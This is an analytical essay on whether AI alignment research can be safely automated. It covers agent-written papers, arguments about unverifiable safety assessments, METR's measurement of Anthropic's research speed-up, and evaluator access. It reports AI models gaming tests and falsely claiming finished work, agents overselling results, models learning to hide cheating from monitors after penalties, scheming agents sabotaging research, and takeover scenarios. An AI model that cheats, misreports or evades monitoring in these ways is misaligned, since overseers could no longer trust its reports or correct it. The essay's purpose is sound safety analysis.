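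#### How much two papers can show

Before the trial, 12 of the project's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. If that estimate was right and the two results were independent, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time, so two rejections are compatible with agents that succeed fairly often.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how they designed the trial and read the results. The team repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a real dataset to work with but had many of the same problems, so the original software is probably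 not the main cause of them.

The authors' reviews are probably a better guide to research quality than an automatic score, but they were still made soon after the work was finished. Other researchers may take years to find out whether a result holds up and is useful. Even conference reviewers often disagree. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

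### Alignment work without a fast score

Chen and colleagues say their method would not cover several kinds of alignment work. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. The method would also not cover hard-to-supervise tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but does not say. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an automated researcher's errors on such tasks could go undetected. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

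In the earlier savings advice example, an agent could propose a new way to train the assistant and have a model ready within an hour, but finding out whether users were better off would take six months. If five agents each tested one method at a time, 150 methods would take 15 years. With 150 agents, the first results for all the methods would arrive after six months, but each method would need its own group of users, and no agent could learn from another's results before choosing what to test. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, agents that could not see one another's results closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

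## Arguments over whether automated alignment research can be checked

In all three trials, either a program or an expert could judge the agents' work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what happens when neither can do so reliably. They worry that agents could produce alignment research that looks convincing, passes human review, and leads a developer to release a dangerous model by mistake.

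### How an honest mistake could lead to an unsafe release

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses many copies of its current model, alongside human researchers, to study how to make the next model safe. Here "safe" means that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Someone then combines the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the next model, which helps to assess the one after it, and people do less of the work each time.

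The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Among models that a developer considers 99% likely to be safe, about one in 100 should turn out to be unsafe.

This plan could fail because the current model is already scheming and sabotages the research, or because the researchers find no solution and know it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

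Their argument starts from a difference in feedback between capability research and alignment research. In capability research, a developer can run a benchmark, change the model's training and run the benchmark again. In alignment research, the direct signal would be whether a released model takes harmful actions, and a developer can't give a model the chance to cause serious harm just to find out. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal workings, and small models deliberately trained to misbehave.

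Someone then has to decide what the results imply about the real model. Suppose researchers teach a small model to deceive people, then find a training method that stops it. They still have to judge whether the method would work on a much larger model that had learned to deceive on its own. No program can check the answer, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear success criteria and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A task without clear criteria can still be easy to supervise if people judge it reliably. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few could write down exactly what makes it one.

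If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents will learn the flaws, and human reviewers with the same flaws will probably miss the resulting errors.

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later results expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Their mistake did little harm, but a developer that wrongly believes a model is safe will release it, and the result that exposes the mistake may be a catastrophe.

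The contrast with capability research is somewhat exaggerated, since capability benchmarks can be wrong too, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. But a developer that trusts a faulty coding benchmark mostly loses time and money.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble from agents:

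1. Training optimises agents' research for human approval more strongly than human research, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is in a test. A reviewer might never think to check the file names.
3. Copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
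4. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections between studies.
5. A solution for extremely capable models may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

Suppose 100 papers contain ten coding errors, of which reviewers catch nine, and ten errors of interpretation, of which they catch two. Training the agents for approval teaches them to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the next 100 papers contain one coding error and, again, ten errors of interpretation. Reviewers now find about three errors instead of 11 and conclude that the research is much better, but the number of errors they miss has fallen only from nine to about eight.

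The damage could spread further if agents also design the measures. In the weak-to-strong trial, people defined the score that the agents optimised. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty and nobody notices, every later agent that optimises that measure will inherit the flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models make many errors on difficult tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But people caught these errors, which makes them weak evidence about the errors people would miss. Bowkis and colleagues did not measure whether agents' research contains more undetected errors than human research.

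Some of the five problems also seem easier to reduce than others. A developer could have models from several companies check one another, or use agents' speed to repeat important experiments instead of producing more papers. Neither would help much if every model had learned the same mistaken assumption from the same scientific literature.

### Ten favourable studies

A developer can combine studies incorrectly even if each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe several papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

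Suppose a study comes out favourably 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is unsafe. Each favourable result then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the odds start out even and the studies are independent, ten favourable results give

(0.8 / 0.4)^10 = 2^10 = 1,024 to 1

The chance that the model is unsafe appears to be about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. In that case the studies are uninformative, and each comes out favourably 80% of the time whether or not the model is safe. A safe model still has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.107, of getting ten favourable results. For an unsafe model the probability is

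0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0107 = 0.0108

The odds that the model is safe are therefore 0.107 to 0.0108, or about 10 to 1, so the chance that it is unsafe is about 9%. A developer who assumed the studies were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

More studies based on the same theory would hardly help. Even a thousand favourable results could not raise the odds above 10 to 1, because there would still be a 10% chance that the studies would give the same results for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Halving that chance would raise the odds to about 20 to 1, so testing the theory would be much more useful than running ten more studies that assume it.

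Using studies with different assumptions helps even more. In this table each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others:

| What the ten favourable studies assume | Odds that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| One assumption shared by all ten | 10 to 1 |
| Two assumptions, each shared by five studies | 61 to 1 |
| A separate assumption for each study | 395 to 1 |
| Nothing that could be wrong | 1,024 to 1 |

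The developer may not know which row applies. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique, but papers written by copies of the same model may share a blind spot that neither mentions. Studies can also become linked suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible will fail at once.

The developer could base its assessment on a few important papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which diagram how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but an engineer can include only the dependencies they know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Developers could score these by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from them. This would make the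 evidence easier to read, but if the original studies all contained the same mistake, new studies that captured them accurately would repeat it.

### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues by a member of the same institute's alignment team, uses drug testing to explain the trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients provides direct evidence of whether it works, but the drug might kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not predict its effect on patients well.

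In capability work, a developer can often move gradually toward more direct feedback. For example, it might train an AI to trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and finally to increase a company's value by any legal means. Each step carries greater financial and legal risk, but the developer can usually recover from a failure and try again. Even something as vague as the quality of a research idea eventually affects something measurable, such as benchmark results. The resulting AI could still be misaligned, but collecting the feedback is fairly safe.

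There may be no safe and reasonably direct feedback on whether an extremely powerful system is aligned. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust its training. Researchers could instead reward work that looks good to human evaluators, but errors could again go undetected.

This problem is different from delayed feedback. In the savings example, a developer can learn how the advice turned out by waiting six months, but waiting does not help if the only conclusive evidence would be a disaster. The developer might also be unable to wait until enough people have used the model, because the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

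The argument applies best to sudden, irreversible failures. Sycophancy, fabricated records and unauthorised access have all caused harm that developers could observe and then try to prevent. According to the note, one of the main disagreements is whether lessons from those failures apply to much more capable models.

### Automating the checkable work first

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, agrees that checking the research could be a serious problem. But he thinks much alignment research is checkable, and distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it:

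- "Number go up" research aims to improve a clear measurement, such as a model's error rate.
- Normal science has no single score, but experiments and mathematics can show that an idea is wrong.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to rely on thinking and arguing.

Many alignment experiments resemble normal science, which people have been fairly good at judging. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating those experiments first and using them to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. Researchers can also run these experiments at the speed of computers, which is an advantage over experiments in biology or physics.

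Researchers could score methods of supervising AI by testing them on problems whose answers the researchers already know. For example, they could ask physicists from other fields to use an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI has not seen. If the physicists succeed with one method of supervision and fail with another, that is evidence about which method works. Researchers could also add subtle mistakes to philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them.

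Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. This weakens the worry that automated researchers will make arguments people cannot follow, since the first ones would not need to produce superhuman work.

He also points out that people can judge how a result was produced as well as the result itself. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because most suspects could not invent one. Similarly, an agent's behavior on problems researchers can check gives them some evidence about whether to trust it on slightly harder problems they cannot check.

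Carlsmith concedes several limits. Scheming agents could manipulate evidence about their behavior. An error in a safety assessment can do much more harm than an error in ordinary capability research. The work might take too long. Combining different kinds of evidence into a safety assessment is itself partly conceptual.

That last concession means Carlsmith's plan still ends with a task that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues think such tasks also arise earlier, because even an automated safety test requires judgement about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial support this view, because the agents built working experiments but made poor decisions about what to test. Carlsmith's plan could still usefully reduce the amount of unsupported judgement.

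### Learning from failures one model at a time

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is more optimistic about iteration. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". On this view, developers can improve their methods as each new model reveals what the old methods missed, so they don't have to design a perfect safeguard for a distant superintelligence.

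Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further, writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no new model to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, because building one takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. According to Transformer, he quit his safety job because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment research.

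Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes at length a similar argument from aviation by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker. Engineers did not need a grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue caused a crash, for example, they required engine inspections. They also test aircraft before anything goes wrong, build in backups and monitor for unusual behaviour. Decker expects AI safety to develop the same way.

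In reply, Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which Decker is the slave of powerful but extremely slow demons. They beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and each of his friends, and give the copies superhuman strength. His past obedience would be poor evidence of how the copies would use that strength.

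The demon story involves someone who hides his intentions, whereas Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents do not hide theirs. But iteration can fail even without deception. Investigators know when a plane has crashed and can examine the wreckage, but if nobody notices an error in a safety assessment, the developer doesn't know there is anything to investigate. Garriga-Alonso's confidence is therefore justified only if failures are noticeable as well as survivable.

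Good behaviour in current models does not settle the disagreement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

### When penalties make cheating harder to see

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, calls the available fixes "promising but partial" in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. According to the accompanying summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he thinks models increasingly cheat to get high scores. The summary adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

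When a monitor flags fewer tasks after training, the flag rate alone can't show whether the model is cheating less or the monitor is missing more. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so it flags 8% of tasks. The developer penalises the flagged behaviour, and the flag rate falls to 1%. The model may now cheat on only 1.25% of tasks, with the monitor still catching 80% of the cheating, or it may still cheat on 10% of tasks, with the monitor now catching only a tenth of it.

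Carefully examining 300 random tasks could distinguish these cases, since the sample would contain about four instances of cheating in one case and about 30 in the other. But that requires a reviewer who can recognise cheating that the monitor misses, and there may be no such reviewer for hard-to-supervise tasks.

Some experimental evidence supports Christiano's worry. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning. The penalty hid the cheating but did not remove it.

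However, penalties can also work. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) reports on models trained with lie detectors, using a dataset of 65,000 artificial conversations. Models trained with accurate detectors were overwhelmingly honest, while those trained with poor detectors gave deceptive responses more than 80% of the time. The result of a penalty therefore depends on the quality of the detector, which a developer can measure only where it already has a good way to tell whether a model is lying.

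Christiano expects this kind of checking to get harder. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will need AI systems to review other AI systems. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

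He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He also says that no quantitative model supports this number, so it is a judgement.

### Whether failures stay recoverable

The 2026 intrusions fit both Garriga-Alonso's view and Christiano's. Developers changed their practices afterwards, which is roughly how learning from mistakes should work. But according to the 80,000 Hours summary of Christiano's view, the Hugging Face intrusion followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely.

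A record of survived failures cannot settle this by itself. If each failure has the same independent chance of being unrecoverable, surviving ten in a row rules out only chances above about 26%, at 95% confidence. More capable models might also cause failures that are harder to recover from than any in the record.

Better evidence would come from how incidents change as models become more capable. Garriga-Alonso's position would be stronger if developers detected failures sooner with their own monitors, contained them quickly, and found that their fixes also worked on later models. Christiano's position would be stronger if agents kept copies of themselves running outside a developer's control for weeks, even if the developer eventually shut them down, or if a failure returned in a less visible form after each fix.

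### Whether small steps keep the evidence valid

Leike's approach works best if lessons from one model apply to the next. Smaller steps between models should help, but the developer then needs more of them. Suppose it takes ten steps to reach a certain level of capability, and each safety assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. The chance of at least one wrong approval is about 18%. With 20 steps half as large, the total risk stays about the same if the error rate per step falls to 1%, and drops to about 10% if the rate falls to 0.5%. Smaller steps therefore reduce the total risk only if the error rate per step falls by a larger proportion than the step size.

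An early error could also affect later assessments, because each model helps evaluate its successor. The gap between the newest model and its human reviewers can keep growing even if the gap between successive models stays small.

A test's validity can change abruptly even when capability improves gradually. In peralice's tentative experiment, mentioning a benchmark barely affected cheating in Fable 5.1 but greatly reduced it in Fable 5.2. If this difference is real, a developer who used Fable 5.1 to predict how evaluation awareness would affect Fable 5.2's results would have been badly wrong.

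Developers could test this for each new model by comparing the forecasts from deployment simulation with real use and later re-audits. If the errors stayed small across several generations, including for behaviour that had changed, Leike would have good evidence for iteration. A sudden jump in the errors would count against his view, as would re-audits finding that the original tests had missed a growing share of misbehaviour.

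### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Developers can train agents on tasks with known answers and hope the skills carry over to tasks without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues think it is hard to verify whether they do. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This could help it design better tests, but if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict misleading results. Models' ability to write well is weak evidence that skills carry over to hard-to-supervise tasks, because people can usually judge writing and so train models on it directly.

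Experience with current agents gives some reason for concern. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on tasks that are harder or that a program cannot easily check. A reader's comment on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* similarly describes agents that fail at a task, leave part of the code unwritten and announce that everything works. These are users' impressions, not measured rates, but they concern the kind of work in which carry-over matters most.

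Experiments on how behaviour generalises have produced mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two. In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model in the worst environments they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. When they told the model it would be graded and made the grader visible, it misbehaved on those tests too.

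The cheating did not spread to everything the model did, which is reassuring. But if good habits are equally specific to the setting where they were learned, an agent that learns to be careful on graded research may be less careful on research that nobody can grade.

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. propose similar experiments to find out. Researchers can give agents a question that people answered only after the agents' training data ended, then compare the agents' conclusions and confidence with the answer. They can also have non-experts supervise the agents on tasks that experts know how to judge. If further training on checkable tasks made the agents more accurate and less overconfident on these questions, Carlsmith's plan would look more promising. If the agents got better at coding but stayed just as overconfident about what their experiments implied, that would support Bowkis et al.

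Such experiments can only use questions that someone eventually answered. An agent might do well on those and still be wrong about a future model that nobody can safely test.

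## Measurements of AI research speed and of human review

A slow check matters more when development moves further before the result arrives. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies themselves have provided most of the details about their technology, so outsiders have had little chance to measure how fast development moves. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unusually close look at its research.

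### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and published its conclusions on November 5. thezvi quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

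METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish is that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

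Accounts of the report give two ranges for the speed-up. The narrower one, 1.5 to 2.8, is a 95% confidence interval for the growth of the index. The wider one, 1.3 to 3, expresses METR's uncertainty about its overall conclusion. Thezvi calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR writes only that it "would not be surprised" by a true figure near either end, and doesn't assign the range a probability.

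In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas explains the comparison with invented numbers. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled. This would not mean that Anthropic releases models twice as often or that each employee gets twice as much done.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

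Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this could soon change. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

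#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public unable to examine much of the evidence for the 80% figure.

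uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, includes METR's admission that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about it. Most of those who worked on the project, but not all, came to believe in the doubling.

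METR's team does not seem to have been looking for this result. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The index is also a proxy

The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, which METR lists as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. If capabilities that are easy to measure improve faster than others, as Pachocki believes, the index could rise twice as fast as before while models' advice about savings improves no faster. Anthropic's researchers presumably use benchmarks to decide which training methods to keep, so the index is probably under some optimisation pressure.

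The estimated speed-up also depends on the comparison period. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In Thomas's example, a speed-up of 1.9 times raises the pace from 15 points a year to 28.5. If a more typical starting pace were 18 points a year, the speed-up would be only about 1.6 times.

METR may also have underestimated it. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

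Public data support some acceleration in AI capabilities but do not establish its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This trend was roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models, though several other curves fitted almost as well. A new kind of model could therefore account for much of an apparent acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

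Outsiders also cannot test some of the most important models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased models, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. According to thezvi, including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

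Revenue is another outside measure, since customers pay for usefulness, not benchmark scores. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

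### Other measures of the same research

Anthropic's August risk report had given a lower figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company considered that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic's conclusion is closer to METR's than it looks, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI would have made the research 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. Research would then be twice as fast as before, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. This calculation leaves out any help AI was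 already giving in the earlier period.

The difference in definitions does not fully excuse the August report, however. KSL reports that METR also reviewed a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic also publishes an index of research automation. In September 2026, it estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. thezvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most internal research by mid-2027.

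The index measures the share of work led by AI, not the speed of research. If Claude led a quarter of the projects but took as long as a person would, the index would read 25% even though research was no faster. If people led every project and finished in half the time with Claude's help, it would read 0% even though research was twice as fast. The people METR interviewed described something closer to the second case, so the index could miss much of the current acceleration.

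#### Surveys and counts of code

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

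Even an accurate answer of 12 could be compatible with a doubling. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time is

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

The work as a whole goes only about twice as fast because some steps, such as training runs, take just as long however quickly someone wrote the code.

Anthropic's surveys had drawn criticism before. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks how the question in an earlier survey was worded and how long people spent answering it. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR is sceptical even of this estimate.

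Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they can mislead if the code becomes worse or wordier. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, each researcher's total output must have more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

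Under a common economic formula, eight times as much code could yield far less than eight times as much research. If coding makes up a share s of a researcher's work and people keep dividing their time the same way, total output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 when s is one-third. Progress at the company would probably rise by less than that, because experiments also need computing power.

### What more code means for review

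Merging eight times as much code also makes review harder. Suppose each engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code. With the same number of engineers, each would now have to read for eight hours a day at the old pace, read eight times as fast, or leave most of the code to AI reviewers.

Automatic tests cannot simply replace human reviewers. METR's *Notes* summarises a study in which software project maintainers judged solutions written by recent AI agents. The solutions had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half. If reviewers at an AI company relied on passing tests to keep up, they could let through many changes they would once have sent back.

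A company might watch how often reviewers merge a change and how often somebody later reverts one, meaning that they remove it again. If both rates stayed flat while the amount of code grew, this would look reassuring. But a flat merge rate can hide a decline in both the code and the reviewing, as in this invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a fault | 20% | 30% |
| Share of faulty changes that reviewers catch | 75% | 50% |
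| Changes rejected | 15% | 15% |
| Changes merged with a fault | 5% | 15% |

Reviewers merge 85% of changes in both periods, but the share of submitted changes that are faulty and still get merged has tripled. If the company also submits eight times as many changes, it merges 24 times as many faulty ones.

A flat revert rate is good evidence that the company has not merged many more faults that break something within days. It is much weaker evidence about a security hole that nobody finds for a year, or a mistake in a safety test that makes results look better than they are. Reverting a change also gets harder as people and agents build more code on top of it, so a fast-moving team may keep some changes that it would once have removed.

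In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and to an argument that overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos Preview by the time of the review.

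Anthropic published its August risk report on August 14, and METR's *Updates* dates the review of the report's section on automated research to November 5, 12 weeks later. The report rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, also highlights a gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that lasted 11 months before Anthropic noticed it.

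### Feedback time at double speed

The amount of development that happens before a developer can respond to a failure is

pace × (outcome delay + detection delay + correction delay)

Multiplying an outcome delay by the research speedup gives the progress made during the delay, in months at the old pace. A six-month delay spans six months of progress at the old pace and 12 at double that pace. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, it spans 7.8 to 18 months.

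AI can shorten some of these delays. It can run a test suite, read millions of log entries, group complaints by cause and write a first version of a fix. Anthropic needed only two days to find its breaches in more than 141,000 test runs once it had begun to search. But AI cannot shorten the six-month outcome delay in the savings example, where detection took three more months and correction took two:

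| | Total delay | Progress during the delay, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 11 months | 11 |
| Double pace, same delays | 11 months | 22 |
| Double pace, detection and correction twice as fast | 8.5 months | 17 |
| Double pace, immediate detection and correction | 6 months | 12 |

In the last row, the developer notices and fixes the problem the moment the outcome appears, but its models have still advanced further than they did at the old pace. Faster detection and repair can fully make up for faster development only while the pace is below about 1.8 times (11/6) the original. If a failure is visible on the first day, such as a break-in recorded in a log, faster detection and repair can make up for any increase in pace.

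An early measure could shorten the wait for feedback, but tests can become less useful as models improve. METR describes work from November 2026 on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models had become better at telling the two kinds apart, often from signs that an environment was fake or a task was a trap.

The formula is too simple because it assumes that a month of progress is equally disruptive for every proxy. The twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, and a model could improve greatly at mathematics without changing how it gives financial advice. An old measurement of its advice would then remain useful for longer than the table indicates. More frequent corrections can also make matters worse if they rely on outdated results, as the delayed-correction equation showed.

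### Pausing training

A pause reduces the average pace while outcomes from existing models keep arriving. In the savings example, a two-week pause at double pace reduces what the developer completes during the 11-month delay from 22 months of progress to about 21. To bring that back to 11, the developer would have to pause for half of the delay or work at half the speed.

The developer also has to use the pause to gather the missing evidence, which requires people to be using the current model and somebody to follow up on what happens to them. A pause right after an unreleased model finishes training gives the developer time to run more tests, but it produces no outcomes from users of that model. If researchers keep designing better training methods during the pause, the next run may make a larger jump, which would undo part of the benefit.

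A short pause can be useful when the delay is in detecting or correcting problems. Two weeks may be enough to repair a monitor or search old transcripts.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company for a long time. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

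Evaluators could shorten the detection delay, though they do not change the pace of development or the outcome delay. In the savings example, cutting detection from three months to one would reduce the total delay to nine months, which is equivalent to 18 months of progress at the old pace instead of 22. Evaluators could also report warnings that staff overlooked or failed to pass on, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion.

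Earlier, shorter visits suggest that outsiders can find problems quickly. METR reports that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. Testers could trigger these weaknesses on demand, so the exercises are not evidence that outsiders would find harm to users that develops slowly any sooner than the company would.

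CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises doubts about independence.

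Excluding customer data seems to be a particular problem for slow outcomes, because that data might contain the first signs that advice had gone wrong. Privacy is a good reason to exclude it, but evaluators would then depend on the company to follow up with its users.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A rule could bar a developer from continuing training until it has produced a safety case and an outside reviewer has accepted it.

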